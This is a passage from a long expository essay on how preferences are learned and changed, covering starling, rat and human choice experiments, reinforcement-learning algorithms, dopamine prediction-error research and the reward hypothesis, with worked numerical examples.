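Animals can also come to value the same food differently depending on how hungry they were when they first ate it. *Locust research could tell us why Elvis preferred peanut butter sandwiches* (2006) describes an experiment by Alex Kacelnik, Spencer Behmer and Lorena Pompilio. Locusts that had eaten peppermint-flavoured grass when hungry and lemon-flavoured grass when less hungry later preferred peppermint. When the researchers swapped the flavours, the preference reversed.

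Pompilio and Kacelnik measured how strong this preference was in starlings. The birds learned to peck one key for food when they were hungry and another when they had already eaten. The second key always delivered food after 10 seconds. When the first key also took 10 seconds, the birds strongly preferred it. They still mildly preferred it when it was slower, and became indifferent only when it took 17.5 seconds. Learning about a food source while hungry therefore offset about 7.5 seconds of extra waiting. The birds knew how long each key took, and their hunger at the time of choosing did not affect their preference.

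Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022), in *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, report similar results in pigeons and fish. They argue that the mechanism probably works well in the wild, where food tends to benefit an animal most when the animal is hungry or food is scarce. In the laboratory, the animals get equally good foods while they are in different states, so their preference looks like a mistake.

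Preferences also depend on which alternatives were available during learning. In *Context-dependent utility overrides absolute memory as a determinant of choice*, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2009) trained starlings in two settings, presenting the keys one at a time. The keys delivered food after 5 or 10 seconds in one setting, and after 10 or 20 seconds in the other. When the birds could later choose between the two 10-second keys, they preferred the one that had been the better key in its setting. In another version, the better key in one setting took 14 seconds and the worse key in the other took 10. The birds were indifferent between these two keys, although they preferred the 10-second key when they met both in the same setting. In *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2013) repeated the experiment with two equal delays, and could predict the birds'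 choices from how quickly they had responded to each key on its own.

These results seem to conflict with incentive learning, because the rats' current thirst affected their behaviour once they had the right experience, while the starlings' current hunger did not. But lever pressing measures how much an animal wants one thing, whereas a choice shows only which of two things it wants more. Suppose a hungry starling values the two keys at 8 and 5, and eating halves both values. The bird would then work less for either key but still prefer the first. Researchers could test this by measuring how hard starlings work for each key when hungry and when fed.

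If an animal remembered only one value for each food, rats that first tasted the drink while not thirsty should have valued it less even when they were thirsty again. Lopez and colleagues found no reliable sign of this, which suggests that the rats learned separate values for the two states. But the rats had also drunk it many times while thirsty during training, which could have replaced the lower value.

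### Liking what is familiar

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc argued that people can come to like something merely by encountering it repeatedly, even if it never brings them a benefit. He showed people invented words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of men, each up to 25 times, and varied which ones each person saw most often. The more often people had seen a word or character, the more favourable they guessed its meaning to be. They also expected to like a man more if they had seen his photograph more often.

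People can come to prefer things they have seen before, even when they don't recognise them. In 1980 William Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc showed people irregular octagons for a thousandth of a second each. When people later saw each octagon beside a new one, they recognised the old one 48% of the time, about as often as by guessing, but preferred it 60% of the time.

Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of more than 200 experiments found a modest overall correlation, about 0.26, between exposure to something and liking it. A larger analysis by Matthew Montoya and colleagues in 2017 found that liking typically rises with exposure and then falls.

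People may come to like familiar things because something they have met many times without harm is probably safe. Another explanation is that familiar things are easier to perceive, and people mistake this ease for liking. If the second explanation is right, exposure can raise an item's place on a scale of liking even when the person has learned nothing about what the item is good for.

### Does choosing something make people like it more?

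In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let them choose between two, and then asked them to rate them all again. Their ratings rose for the appliance they had chosen and fell for the one they had rejected. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable about having rejected something good or chosen something flawed, and reduce the discomfort by changing their preferences.

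Psychologists found similar results for half a century, including in young children, people with amnesia and capuchin monkeys. But *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that Brehm's design can produce this pattern even if nobody's preferences change.

Suppose someone's true liking for two posters is 6.6 for A and 7.4 for B. Ratings are noisy, and both posters happen to get a 7. The person then chooses B because they like it more. When they rate the posters again, the expected ratings are 7.4 for B and 6.6 for A. The chosen poster gains 0.4 on average and the rejected one loses 0.4, a spread of 0.8, even though the person's liking hasn't changed. If choices are also noisy, and the person picks B only 80% of the time, the average spread is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48. The spread disappears only if choices are unrelated to preferences or ratings measure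 preferences perfectly.

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated 10,000 free-choice experiments, each with ten people and 80 items whose true values never changed. The ratings of chosen items still rose relative to those of rejected items after difficult choices, but hardly at all after easy ones. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, since easy choices should cause little discomfort. Many researchers had used easy choices as their comparison, but the simulation shows that this can't separate the theory from the statistical artefact. Ranking the items or measuring brain activity wouldn't avoid the problem, because those measures are noisy too.

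A better comparison group rates everything twice before choosing. Their choices can't have affected their ratings, so any spread must come from the artefact. Chen and Risen found a spread in this group too. Researchers can then test whether the spread is larger when people choose after the first rating but before the second. Another solution is to make the choice blind. In 2010 Tali Sharot and colleagues led people to believe that they were choosing between holiday destinations hidden behind meaningless symbols. People later rated the destinations they had supposedly chosen more highly than before, but not those that a computer had chosen for them.

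*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman of experiments that avoided the artefact, concluded that choices do change preferences. *Decisions bias future choices by modifying hippocampal associative memories* found the same effect in three experiments in which the researchers had created the values. They taught people to associate the two Japanese characters in each pair with the same food, so both should have had the same value. After repeatedly choosing one of them over other characters, people preferred it to the other character in its pair.

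The effect may not extend to every kind of choice. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large experiment on choices involving risk, with the analysis planned in advance, which found no sign that choosing alone changed people's preferences. Choosing probably does change some preferences, but the older experiments can't show by how much, because their results mix real changes with the artefact.

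### Preferences that depend on the question

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found evidence in 1971 that people sometimes work out a preference only when someone asks for it. They used pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% chance of winning $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of winning $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

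People often chose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the long shot. In one experiment, 73% of participants priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. No single scale can explain both answers, because they rank the bets in opposite orders.

In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that poor experimental design caused the effect. They paid people according to their answers and controlled for several other explanations, but the reversals remained. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced most of them to people overpricing the long shot. When people have to answer in dollars, they seem to give more weight to the possible winnings and less to the chance of winning.

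Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec claimed in 2003 that an irrelevant number could change how much people would pay for something. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered about $16. But nearly all the students offered more for a rare wine than for an ordinary one, whatever their digits. The researchers called this coherent arbitrariness, because the overall level of the prices was arbitrary but the prices made sense relative to one another.

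Later attempts to repeat the finding gave mixed results. Oscar Bergman and colleagues found the effect again in 2010, but Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak effects in 2012. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated a related experiment on how much payment people would accept to listen to an annoying noise, and found a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant. In 2020, Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof also failed to shift people's prices for a bottle of wine using an obviously random number. Preference reversals are therefore much stronger evidence that preferences depend on the question.

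Kacelnik and colleagues argue against the view that preferences are constructed at the moment of choice. Their starlings learned the value of each key when it was presented alone, and those values predicted the birds' first choices between keys. This is good evidence that an agent can have a preference before it has to choose. But the starlings had pecked each key many times, while few people have ever priced a bet. People may remember the values of familiar foods but construct values for unfamiliar purchases. If so, the wording of a question should affect people's answers less when they have more experience with the options.

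### Do tastes change, or only circumstances?

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that economists should explain changes in behaviour without assuming that people's basic tastes change. On their view, people don't want music as such, but the appreciation they get from it, which depends on both time and skill. Suppose, in a simplified version:

appreciation = hours of listening × skill

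A beginning music listener with a skill of 1 needs ten hours of listening to get 10 units of appreciation. When practice raises their skill to 2, they need only five. Because each unit now takes half as much time, they may listen to more music and seem to have developed a stronger taste for it, even though they value appreciation exactly as much as before.

Fixed tastes explain the behaviour of Lopez and colleagues' rats well, since their desire to relieve thirst may have stayed the same while they learned what the drink did for them. They explain the starlings' behaviour less well, because the birds got the same food from both keys and knew that one made them wait longer. A defender could say that the birds wanted "food from a source that once relieved hunger", but redefining the goods like this can make fixed tastes fit any behaviour.

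Samuel Bowles argued in 1998 that markets, workplaces and other institutions change people's preferences. He cited research by the sociologist Melvin Kohn, who found that men whose jobs let them make their own decisions were more likely to value independence in their children, while closely supervised men put more weight on obedience. The link might arise because people who value independence choose such jobs, but when Kohn and Carmi Schooler followed men for ten years, they found that jobs and values influenced each other.

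Current circumstances can't easily explain such a persistent change, because the father isn't supervised when he raises his children. Stigler and Becker could answer that he is preparing them for jobs like his own. To test this, researchers could look at fathers who expect their children to do very different work. If such a father still valued obedience, his job would seem to have changed what he wants and not just his beliefs about what will be useful. Bowles also pointed out that this matters for policy, because we can't judge an institution that changes people's preferences simply by how well it satisfies the preferences they had before.

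Franz Dietrich and Christian List suggested in 2013 that preferences depend on which properties of the options motivate a person at the time. In their theory:

x is at least as good as y if and only if R(x) ranks at least as high as R(y)

Here R(x) is the set of x's properties that currently matter to the person. The ranking of these sets stays fixed, but the properties that matter can change. Suppose a traveller cares only about speed and prefers flying to taking the train. A documentary then makes emissions matter to them too. They now compare "fast with high emissions" with "slow with low emissions", and prefer the train. They may have known about the emissions all along, so the documentary needn't have told them anything new.

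The theory predicts, for example, that a person's preference between two options should stay the same if a property that neither option has starts to matter. But almost any change in preference could come from an unobserved change in what matters to the person, so the theory needs separate evidence about motivation, such as the reasons people give beforehand. The theory resembles Walasek and Brown's account of covering values, except that Dietrich and List's fixed ranking can compare whole combinations of properties.

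Preferences can also reverse just because time passes. The psychiatrist Ainslie (2017) argues that people and animals discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, which in a simple form means:

present value = size of reward ÷ (1 + days of delay)

A person is choosing between a reward of 6 in ten days and a reward of 10 in thirteen days, and values each reward at its size divided by one plus the delay in days. Today the rewards are worth 6/11 = 0.55 and 10/14 = 0.71, so the person prefers the larger one. Ten days later they are worth 6 and 10/4 = 2.5, so the person prefers the smaller one. The choice has changed although the rewards, the person's knowledge and the rule they follow are all the same.

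### New preferences and new information

Someone who stops eating oysters may have come to dislike them or may only believe they are unsafe. A clean laboratory report should persuade someone who stopped because they heard the local oysters were contaminated to eat them again, but it won't help if a bout of illness has made the taste itself disgusting.

In expected utility theory, new information changes the probabilities an agent assigns to outcomes, while a new preference between outcomes changes their utilities. Researchers can tell the two apart by giving people the same information about the outcomes and checking whether their choices still differ. The starlings knew the delays, so a difference in information about waiting times can't explain their choices. Many experiments on mere exposure haven't ruled out new information as the explanation, since people may reasonably take familiarity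 as a sign of safety.

Balleine and Dickinson made a food unpleasant to rats by pairing its flavour with illness. Lopez and colleagues describe how the rats worked less for the food only after they had tasted it again. Their reaction to the taste had already changed, and tasting the food taught them that they now disliked it.

Whether incentive learning creates a new preference depends on how we describe the outcome. Lopez and colleagues' rats came to rank the drink lower when they weren't thirsty, which is a new preference between options. But if the outcome is "relief from thirst", the rats may have valued that relief the same throughout and learned only how much of it the drink provided. The same question arises for any agent that learns from a fixed reward, including one trained by reinforcement learning.

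### Can a changing scale still be a common currency?

Ainslie argues that an agent can choose between two options only if they share a common basis for comparison. Most options never compete directly. For example, a person doesn't choose between a bet in a poker game and a vote for a politician, but they may have to choose between going to the game and going to the polling station. Ainslie thinks that choices like this connect everything a person could do.

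People who construct their preferences can still have a proximal currency at each moment, as long as they can compare the options when a choice arises. The comparison needn't give the same result next week or in answer to a different question, so their choices over time might not fit any single ultimate currency. The students studied by Ariely and colleagues would be an example if the results were reliable. Each student had a sensible set of prices, but the level of those prices depended on a number unrelated to the products.

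The scale is hard to measure in practice because estimates of utility usually rely on choices made at different times. *Does choice change preferences?* points out that this assumes preferences stay stable. A statistical model can average out random error in choices. But if each choice changes the values behind the next one, or if a person weights the same attributes differently when pricing options than when choosing between them, averaging the answers may produce a scale that the person never used.

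Familiar foods may have more stable values. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports that monkeys' preferences between foods seemed to stay the same across hunger levels. As with the starlings, this shows only that the ranking was stable, and how much the monkeys valued each food could still have changed. A monkey might rank foods the same way all day but give up much less water for any of them after a meal.

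## How does learning from reward produce preferences?

Lopez and colleagues' rats kept working for a drink they no longer needed unless they had already tasted it when they didn't need it. Reinforcement learning provides exact rules for how experience like this could change an agent's preferences. At each step, the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward. It uses the rewards to improve its policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) distinguishes this from supervised learning on the grounds that the agent has no correct examples to copy.

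Under some rules for learning from reward, the agent learns a value for each action and compares the values when it chooses. Under others, it adjusts how likely it is to take each action without storing the actions' values. If brains learn in the second way, an animal could come to prefer water to food without placing the two on a common scale of value when it chooses.

### The values of two levers

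Suppose a rat can press one lever for food and another for water. It is thirstier than it is hungry, so food gives it a reward of 4 and water a reward of 8. (The numbers are invented, and they already put food and water on one scale of reward.) The rat starts with a value of 0 for each lever and updates the value of a lever each time it presses it:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

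The part in brackets is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward the rat got and the reward it expected. With a learning rate of 0.5, each press moves the value halfway to the latest reward.

| Press | Lever | Reward | Prediction error | Value of food lever | Value of water lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Food | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Water | 8 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | Water | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
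| 4 | Food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | Water | 8 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

After the second press the rat values the water lever more, so it prefers that lever. With more presses the values approach 4 and 8. If the rat had always pressed the lever with the higher value, it would have kept pressing the food lever after the first press, because 2 is more than 0, and never discovered the water. Agents of this kind therefore usually pick the action with the highest value but sometimes pick one at random, as McGill University's *Policy-gradient methods* describes.

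Now suppose the rat drinks its fill elsewhere, so that water gives it no reward. The water lever keeps its value of 7 until the rat presses it again. The first press lowers the value to 3.5, which is still above the food lever's 3. The second press lowers it to 1.75, and only then does the rat prefer food.

This rat is a model-free learner, because it stores the values of its actions but not what the actions lead to. A model-based learner knows the consequences of each action and how rewarding they are, and uses this knowledge to work out the action's value when needed. In an example from *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, a driver knows that turning left leads to Cedar Street and how much they want to be there. A model-based rat that knew the lever produced water, and that water was worthless to it when it wasn't thirsty, could stop pressing at once.

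### Rewards that come later

Many actions bring no immediate reward but make a later one possible. Temporal-difference learning handles this by treating the value of the next state as part of the outcome:

new value of state = old value + learning rate × (reward + γ × value of next state − old value)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. If γ is 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its value for each step of delay.

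Suppose a light comes on, then the water lever appears, and pressing it gives the rat its reward of 8. With a learning rate of 0.5, the values change like this:

| Trial | Value of the light | Value of the lever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 4 × 0.5 = 1.8 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.8 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 6 − 1.8) = 3.6 | 7 |
| Eventually | 7.2 | 8 |

On the first trial the light leads to a lever that the rat doesn't yet value, so the rat learns nothing about the light. On later trials the rat has come to value the lever, so it starts to value the light as well. The rat can therefore learn from each step as it happens, without remembering the whole sequence until the water arrives.

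### Policy-gradient learning

A policy-gradient learner stores a weight for each action instead of a value. The weights determine how likely it is to take each action. With two levers, a common formula is:

P(water) = e^(water weight) / (e^(water weight) + e^(food weight))

After each press, the learner makes the action it took more likely, by an amount that depends on the reward:

weight of the lever pressed: add learning rate × reward × (1 − its probability)

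weight of the other lever: subtract learning rate × reward × its probability

Suppose both weights start at 0, so the rat is equally likely to press either lever, and the learning rate is 0.1. If the rat presses water, the water weight rises by 0.1 × 8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the food weight falls by 0.4, which raises the probability of pressing water from 50% to 69%. If it presses food instead, the food weight rises by only 0.2 and the water weight falls by 0.2. On the first press, the water weight therefore rises by 0.1 on average. It keeps rising on average as long as the rat presses both levers, until the rat almost always presses water.

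These weights aren't values, because only the difference between them affects choice and learning. Adding 100 to both turns 0.4 and −0.4 into 100.4 and 99.6, but e^100 cancels out of the formula, so every probability stays the same. Later updates also stay the same, because they depend only on the rewards and the probabilities. Adding 100 to both stored values in the earlier table would also preserve their order, but it would make them false predictions. The rat would expect 107 from the water lever, get 8, and have a prediction error of −99.

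The difference between the weights doesn't measure a difference in value either. If food gave a reward of 7 instead of 4, the rat would learn more slowly but would still end up pressing for water almost every time. Hayden and Niv give an example with four actions that produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0, even though the last two actions are equally good and the second is better than the first.

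Sripada uses rock-paper-scissors to illustrate the same point. The only policy that no opponent can exploit is to play each move a third of the time. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, every move has a value of 0 against an opponent who also plays this way. Adding 10 to every payoff would raise the value of every move to 10 but wouldn't change the best policy.

The lever example is unusually simple because each press brings its whole reward at once. In other tasks, the learner has to use the return, which is the total reward that follows an action. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that using the immediate reward instead generally leads to a worse policy. In the earlier example of salted food and water, a learner that uses immediate rewards learns to choose the food, while one that uses returns learns to choose water because returns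 include the later effect of the salt.

### Actor-critic learning

Actor-critic learning combines the two approaches. The actor is a policy with action weights, and the critic uses temporal-difference learning to estimate the value of each state. The critic's prediction error updates both the action weights and the state values.

Suppose the rat presses each lever half the time. The critic's value for being in front of the levers is the average reward, 6. Pressing water gives a prediction error of 8 − 6 = 2, so the actor becomes more likely to press water. Pressing food gives an error of 4 − 6 = −2, so the actor becomes less likely to press food. Both presses now shift the policy toward water, the larger reward, whereas under the simpler rule pressing food made food more likely.

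Once the rat presses the water lever 90% of the time, the average reward is 7.6, so water gives an error of only 0.4 and food an error of −3.6. The learner never calculates that the levers are worth 8 and 4, because the critic stores a value for the situation, not for each action, and the actor stores only weights.

### Do people learn policies instead of values?

Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021) argue in *Value-free reinforcement learning* that policy-gradient models explain some behavioural and neural findings more simply than models in which people compare learned values. Hayden and Niv also propose that many choices depend on policies that people have learned directly.

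In a 2011 experiment by Li and Daw, people chose between two options and then saw what both would have paid. Their choices, and signals in the basal ganglia, suggested that a good result for one option also counted against the other. If people had been learning a separate value for each option, each value should have depended only on that option's own results.

In another experiment, Palminteri and colleagues (2015) had people learn which of two options was more likely to win money and, separately, which of two others was less likely to lose it. Suppose the worse winning option wins $1 a quarter of the time, the better losing option loses $1 a quarter of the time, and otherwise nothing is won or lost. On average, the two options are worth 25 cents and −25 cents. When people had to choose between options like these, they tended to take the one that could only lose them money. A policy learner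 could make this mistake because it has learned to choose the losing option over its old alternative and to avoid the winning option.

People could also make this mistake if they stored values relative to the average in each context. Relative values would explain why Pompilio and Kacelnik's starlings preferred the key that had been the better option in its context. These experiments are therefore evidence against fixed values that apply in every context, but not clearly against stored values in general.

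*Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, 2023) compared the two kinds of learning more directly, in mice learning to collect a reward. A policy-gradient model fitted the behaviour of nine mice better than a value-learning model with the same number of adjustable parameters. This supports policy learning in that task, though other versions of value learning might fit better.

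Researchers could test for stored values by removing an agent's favourite option. With the four juice options, an agent that had learned all the values would immediately pick the other option worth 3 drops. An agent with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 would have no basis for choosing among the remaining three. An agent still learning might do better. In another of Hayden and Niv's examples, the weights are 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2, so the agent would lean towards the remaining 3-drop option.

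Policy learning can also require more memory than value learning. Fox and Loewenstein point out that a value learner can update after every step, while the usual policy-gradient learner has to remember a whole sequence of actions and rewards. Whether policy learning is the "lightweight" alternative that Bennett and colleagues describe depends on whether one counts the model's parameters or the memory the animal needs.

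### A currency used only in learning

Sripada replies that so-called value-free learners still depend on a common currency. The return determines how far each weight moves and in which direction. It lets the learner compare one attempt with another, even when one brought food and the other brought safety. He concludes that the currency operates during learning, and that the agent doesn't need to consult it when choosing. Fox and Loewenstein had already made a similar argument, describing the return as a temporary estimate of an action's value that the learner uses for an update and then discards.

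Hayden and Niv partly accept this. They define value as the worth of a single item, which corresponds to reward in reinforcement learning, and they grant that adding up different rewards requires a common currency. Their main claim is that the brain doesn't normally represent such values and use them to choose. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether a scale that an agent uses only to learn counts as a currency for choice, and less about how the algorithms work.

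Sripada's argument establishes that an agent needs a common scale of reward if it learns by increasing its total reward from things like food, water and safety. Ranking the rewards isn't enough, because the learner responds to average rewards. As in the earlier gamble between water and rest, changing the sizes of the rewards can change which option has the higher average, even if the rewards stay in the same order.

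Learning from reward doesn't imply that an agent has a proximal currency when it acts. By Spurrett's definition, it has one only if the process that selects its actions uses information about their values. Sripada argues that an optimal policy provides such information, because it indicates which actions maximize expected reward. But a policy that always picks the third juice option indicates only that no other option is better, so the agent couldn't use it to work out how much juice to give up for a shorter wait.

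The argument also doesn't show that brains learn in this way. Sripada's claim that all reinforcement-learning algorithms use a common currency is close to true by definition, since they all aim to increase reward. Animals might acquire some policies by other means, such as inheriting them or repeating an action until it becomes a habit. Fox and Loewenstein trace the need for value to standard assumptions about the goal, such as that agents discount delayed rewards exponentially and don't care about risk. Real animals often violate these assumptions. Without them, a policy learner can still improve if it can judge how successful a whole sequence of actions was, even without dividing that judgement into a value for each action. It would then need a scale for comparing whole sequences, but not for comparing the separate rewards within them.

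### Which control system should the agent follow?

If an agent has both a planning system and a learned policy, the two may favour different actions. Sripada imagines a model-based system that values option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a policy-gradient system favours B. The policy-gradient system doesn't assign values to the options, so its output can't be compared with the 12 and 4.

Sripada proposes the same solution he gives for heuristics. The agent values each system by its past results, minus the time and effort it takes, and follows the one with the higher value. He leaves open whether people select a system before it runs, or let several run and then pick one of the recommendations.

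His main evidence is Kool, Gershman and Cushman's finding that higher stakes lead people to plan more only where planning improves accuracy. If planning takes effort equivalent to 3 units of reward and raises the average reward from 8 to 10, the gain of 2 isn't worth the effort. Doubling all the rewards raises the gain to 4, which is more than the effort. If planning doesn't raise the average reward, people still have no reason to plan when the rewards double.

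*Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (Lei and Solway, 2022) describes a two-step task that researchers often use to separate the two systems. A person picks one of two symbols. The first leads to state X 70% of the time and to state Y 30% of the time, and the second does the opposite. The person then makes another choice, which may bring a reward. Suppose they pick the first symbol, end up in Y by chance, and win. Simple model-free learning makes them more likely to pick the first symbol again. A planner would switch to the second symbol because it leads to Y more often.

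Lei and Solway used four datasets from such tasks, two of them collected by Kool and colleagues, with 553 people after exclusions. They expected people to rely more on planning when the two systems favoured different actions and disagreed more about the options' values. Instead, planning had less influence as the disagreement about values grew, whether or not the systems favoured the same action. People also became more cautious, apparently gathering more evidence before choosing. An account of arbitration therefore has to explain how control depends on disagreement itself, as well as on the benefits and effort of planning.

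Models of this task usually combine the two systems' outputs instead of selecting one of them:

support for an option = planning weight × planned value + habit weight × stored value

The formula assumes that both systems produce values that can be added, so it can't explain how the brain would choose in Sripada's harder case, where one system doesn't produce values. The brain could instead combine the probabilities that each system gives to each option. If planning gave A a 90% chance and the learned policy gave it 20%, an agent that relied equally on both would pick A 55% of the time. This agent would need a common scale for tendencies to act, but not for the values of A and B. It would still need to decide how much to rely on each system, and Kool and colleagues' results suggest that people take the expected benefits into account when they do this.

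### Dopamine and prediction errors

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz and colleagues connected reinforcement learning to the brain. According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, they showed that when animals got juice after responding to a light, the firing of midbrain dopamine neurons reflected the difference between expected and actual value.

In the earlier example with the light and the water lever, temporal-difference learning predicts that the water causes a prediction error of 8 before the rat has learned anything. After learning, the unexpected light causes an error of 0.9 × 7.2, or about 6.5, and the fully expected water causes none. If the water then doesn't arrive, the error is −8. A dopamine neuron that signals the error should therefore respond to the water before learning and to the light after learning, and it should fire less than usual when expected water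 doesn't arrive.

These responses seem to reflect what a reward is worth to the animal as well as its physical size. In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, monkeys bid for juice. One neuron's response to the cue for a medium amount of juice varied with the monkey's bid, although the amount was always the same.

*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* describes a circuit that could calculate the error. When researchers stimulated certain neurons in the striatum, dopamine neurons responded roughly as the formula γ × current value − previous value predicts. During long, steady stimulation, their activity settled slightly below its normal level. If the stimulated neurons signal a constant value of 10 and γ is 0.9, the formula gives 9 − 10 = −1. Stronger stimulation produced a larger drop, as the formula also predicts.

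Researchers still disagree about what dopamine does. In Coddington's experiments, changing dopamine activity had several effects that value learning couldn't explain. A model predicted these effects by having dopamine set the speed of policy learning instead of providing the error. *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity* (Cone, Clopath and Shouval, 2024) also reports that some predictions of temporal-difference learning conflict with experiments, and proposes a different account of dopamine signals.

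Dopamine prediction errors would not settle the dispute about value-free choice, because they could support choice with or without action values. In actor-critic learning, for example, they train a policy that has no action values.

### One signal or many?

In the simplest models, every dopamine neuron carries the same error. Two studies published in *Nature* in June 2025 found differences between neurons. For *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) trained eight mice to associate each of four smells with water that arrived after a different delay (0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds). They recorded from 50 dopamine neurons and found that some discounted delayed rewards much more steeply than others. A neuron's discount factor in this task was correlated with its discount factor in another task, which suggests that the discount factor is a lasting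 property of the cell.

Values computed with several discount factors preserve information that a single value loses. With a γ of 0.5 per second, a reward of 2 after one second and a reward of 8 after three seconds both have a value of 1. With a γ of 0.9, their values are 1.8 and about 5.8. An animal with both values for each reward could distinguish the small, early reward from the large, late one. Masset and colleagues used the responses of the whole group of neurons to estimate when the mice expected water.

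A mixture of discount factors can also make a preference reverse as time passes, as in Ainslie's account of impatience. Suppose an agent faces the earlier choice between 6 units of reward in ten days and 10 in thirteen, and averages two values with daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9:

| | Value of the smaller reward | Value of the larger reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days before the smaller reward | 1.05 | 1.27 |
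| When the smaller reward is available | 6 | 4.27 |

The agent prefers the larger reward at first and the smaller one later. An agent with only one of the two discount factors would not change its preference, because it would always prefer the smaller reward with a factor of 0.5 and the larger with 0.9.

In the other study, *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) found neurons tuned to different reward sizes as well as different delays. The supplement lists 43 identified neurons from six animals. In the model Sousa (2024) developed in her thesis, an agent learns how likely each combination of size and delay is, instead of only the average discounted reward. Such an agent could distinguish a certain reward of 5 from an even chance of 0 or 10, and could then avoid or seek risk depending on its needs.

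These findings are strong evidence against the idea that dopamine broadcasts a single number to the whole brain. They are weaker evidence against a common currency, because an animal can combine many signals into one value before it acts, as the agent in the table does by averaging. The mice in Masset and colleagues' smell task were also learning only about water. A mouse could have a detailed map of when water will arrive and still need some way to compare water with food.

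Dopamine neurons seem to respond differently to different kinds of reward. *Reward Bases* analyses earlier recordings from animals that learned cues for various amounts of juice and banana. The animals preferred the largest amounts of both to the other outcomes, so if every neuron signalled the same prediction error, all of them should have responded strongly to the cues for those amounts. Instead, their responses varied, and the activity of two neurons fell substantially. But another neuron, recorded on the same day as one that was sensitive to juice, tracked overall value regardless of the kind of reward. These dopamine neurons therefore seem to carry separate predictions for particular goods as well as a prediction on a shared scale.

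## Should several goals be combined into one reward?

The rat with two levers got a reward of 4 for food and 8 for water. Whoever set those numbers had already decided how to trade hunger off against thirst. A designer could instead give an agent a separate reward for each need and have it make the trade-off when it acts. Which design is better depends partly on whether a single reward can express every goal an agent might have.

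### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks several goals can be combined into one reward. According to his reward hypothesis, pursuing any goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out which goals this is true of. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries between them.

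If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, every history has a utility. A designer could then set the reward for each step to the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. But that amount may depend on everything that has happened since the start, and an agent can't remember all of it. By contrast, reinforcement learning normally uses a reward that depends only on the latest step.

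For such a reward to exist, the preferences must satisfy one more axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utilities, it requires that:

utility of (t, then A) − utility of (t, then B) = γ(t) × (utility of A − utility of B)

Here t is a single step, A and B are two ways for the history to continue, and γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t. Suppose A has a utility of 8, B has a utility of 4, and γ is 0.9 for a minute of waiting. An agent that has to wait a minute first must still prefer A, by 3.6 instead of 4. An earlier step can weaken or remove a preference about what comes next, but can't reverse it.

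Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward and a discount factor for each step such that:

utility of (t, then A) = reward for t + γ(t) × utility of A

This is the same sum of discounted rewards that temporal-difference learning estimates, except that the discount factor can differ between steps.

### Goals that need a memory, and goals that break the axioms

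An animal that is slightly thirstier than it is hungry can easily violate the added axiom. It prefers a drink to a meal, but having a drink reverses that preference. With one fixed reward for drinking and another for eating, the animal would either drink twice or eat twice.

The solution is to let the agent observe its thirst. Drinking when thirsty and drinking again afterward are then different steps, so they can have different rewards.

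Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar example by David Abel and others, in which the goal is to take a different action in each of two states. The states could be two rooms, each with a left and a right lever. If the agent pressed left in the first room, the right lever in the second has to bring the larger reward, and if it pressed right, the left lever does. No fixed pair of rewards can meet both requirements, although an agent that remembers which lever it pressed could have a suitable reward.

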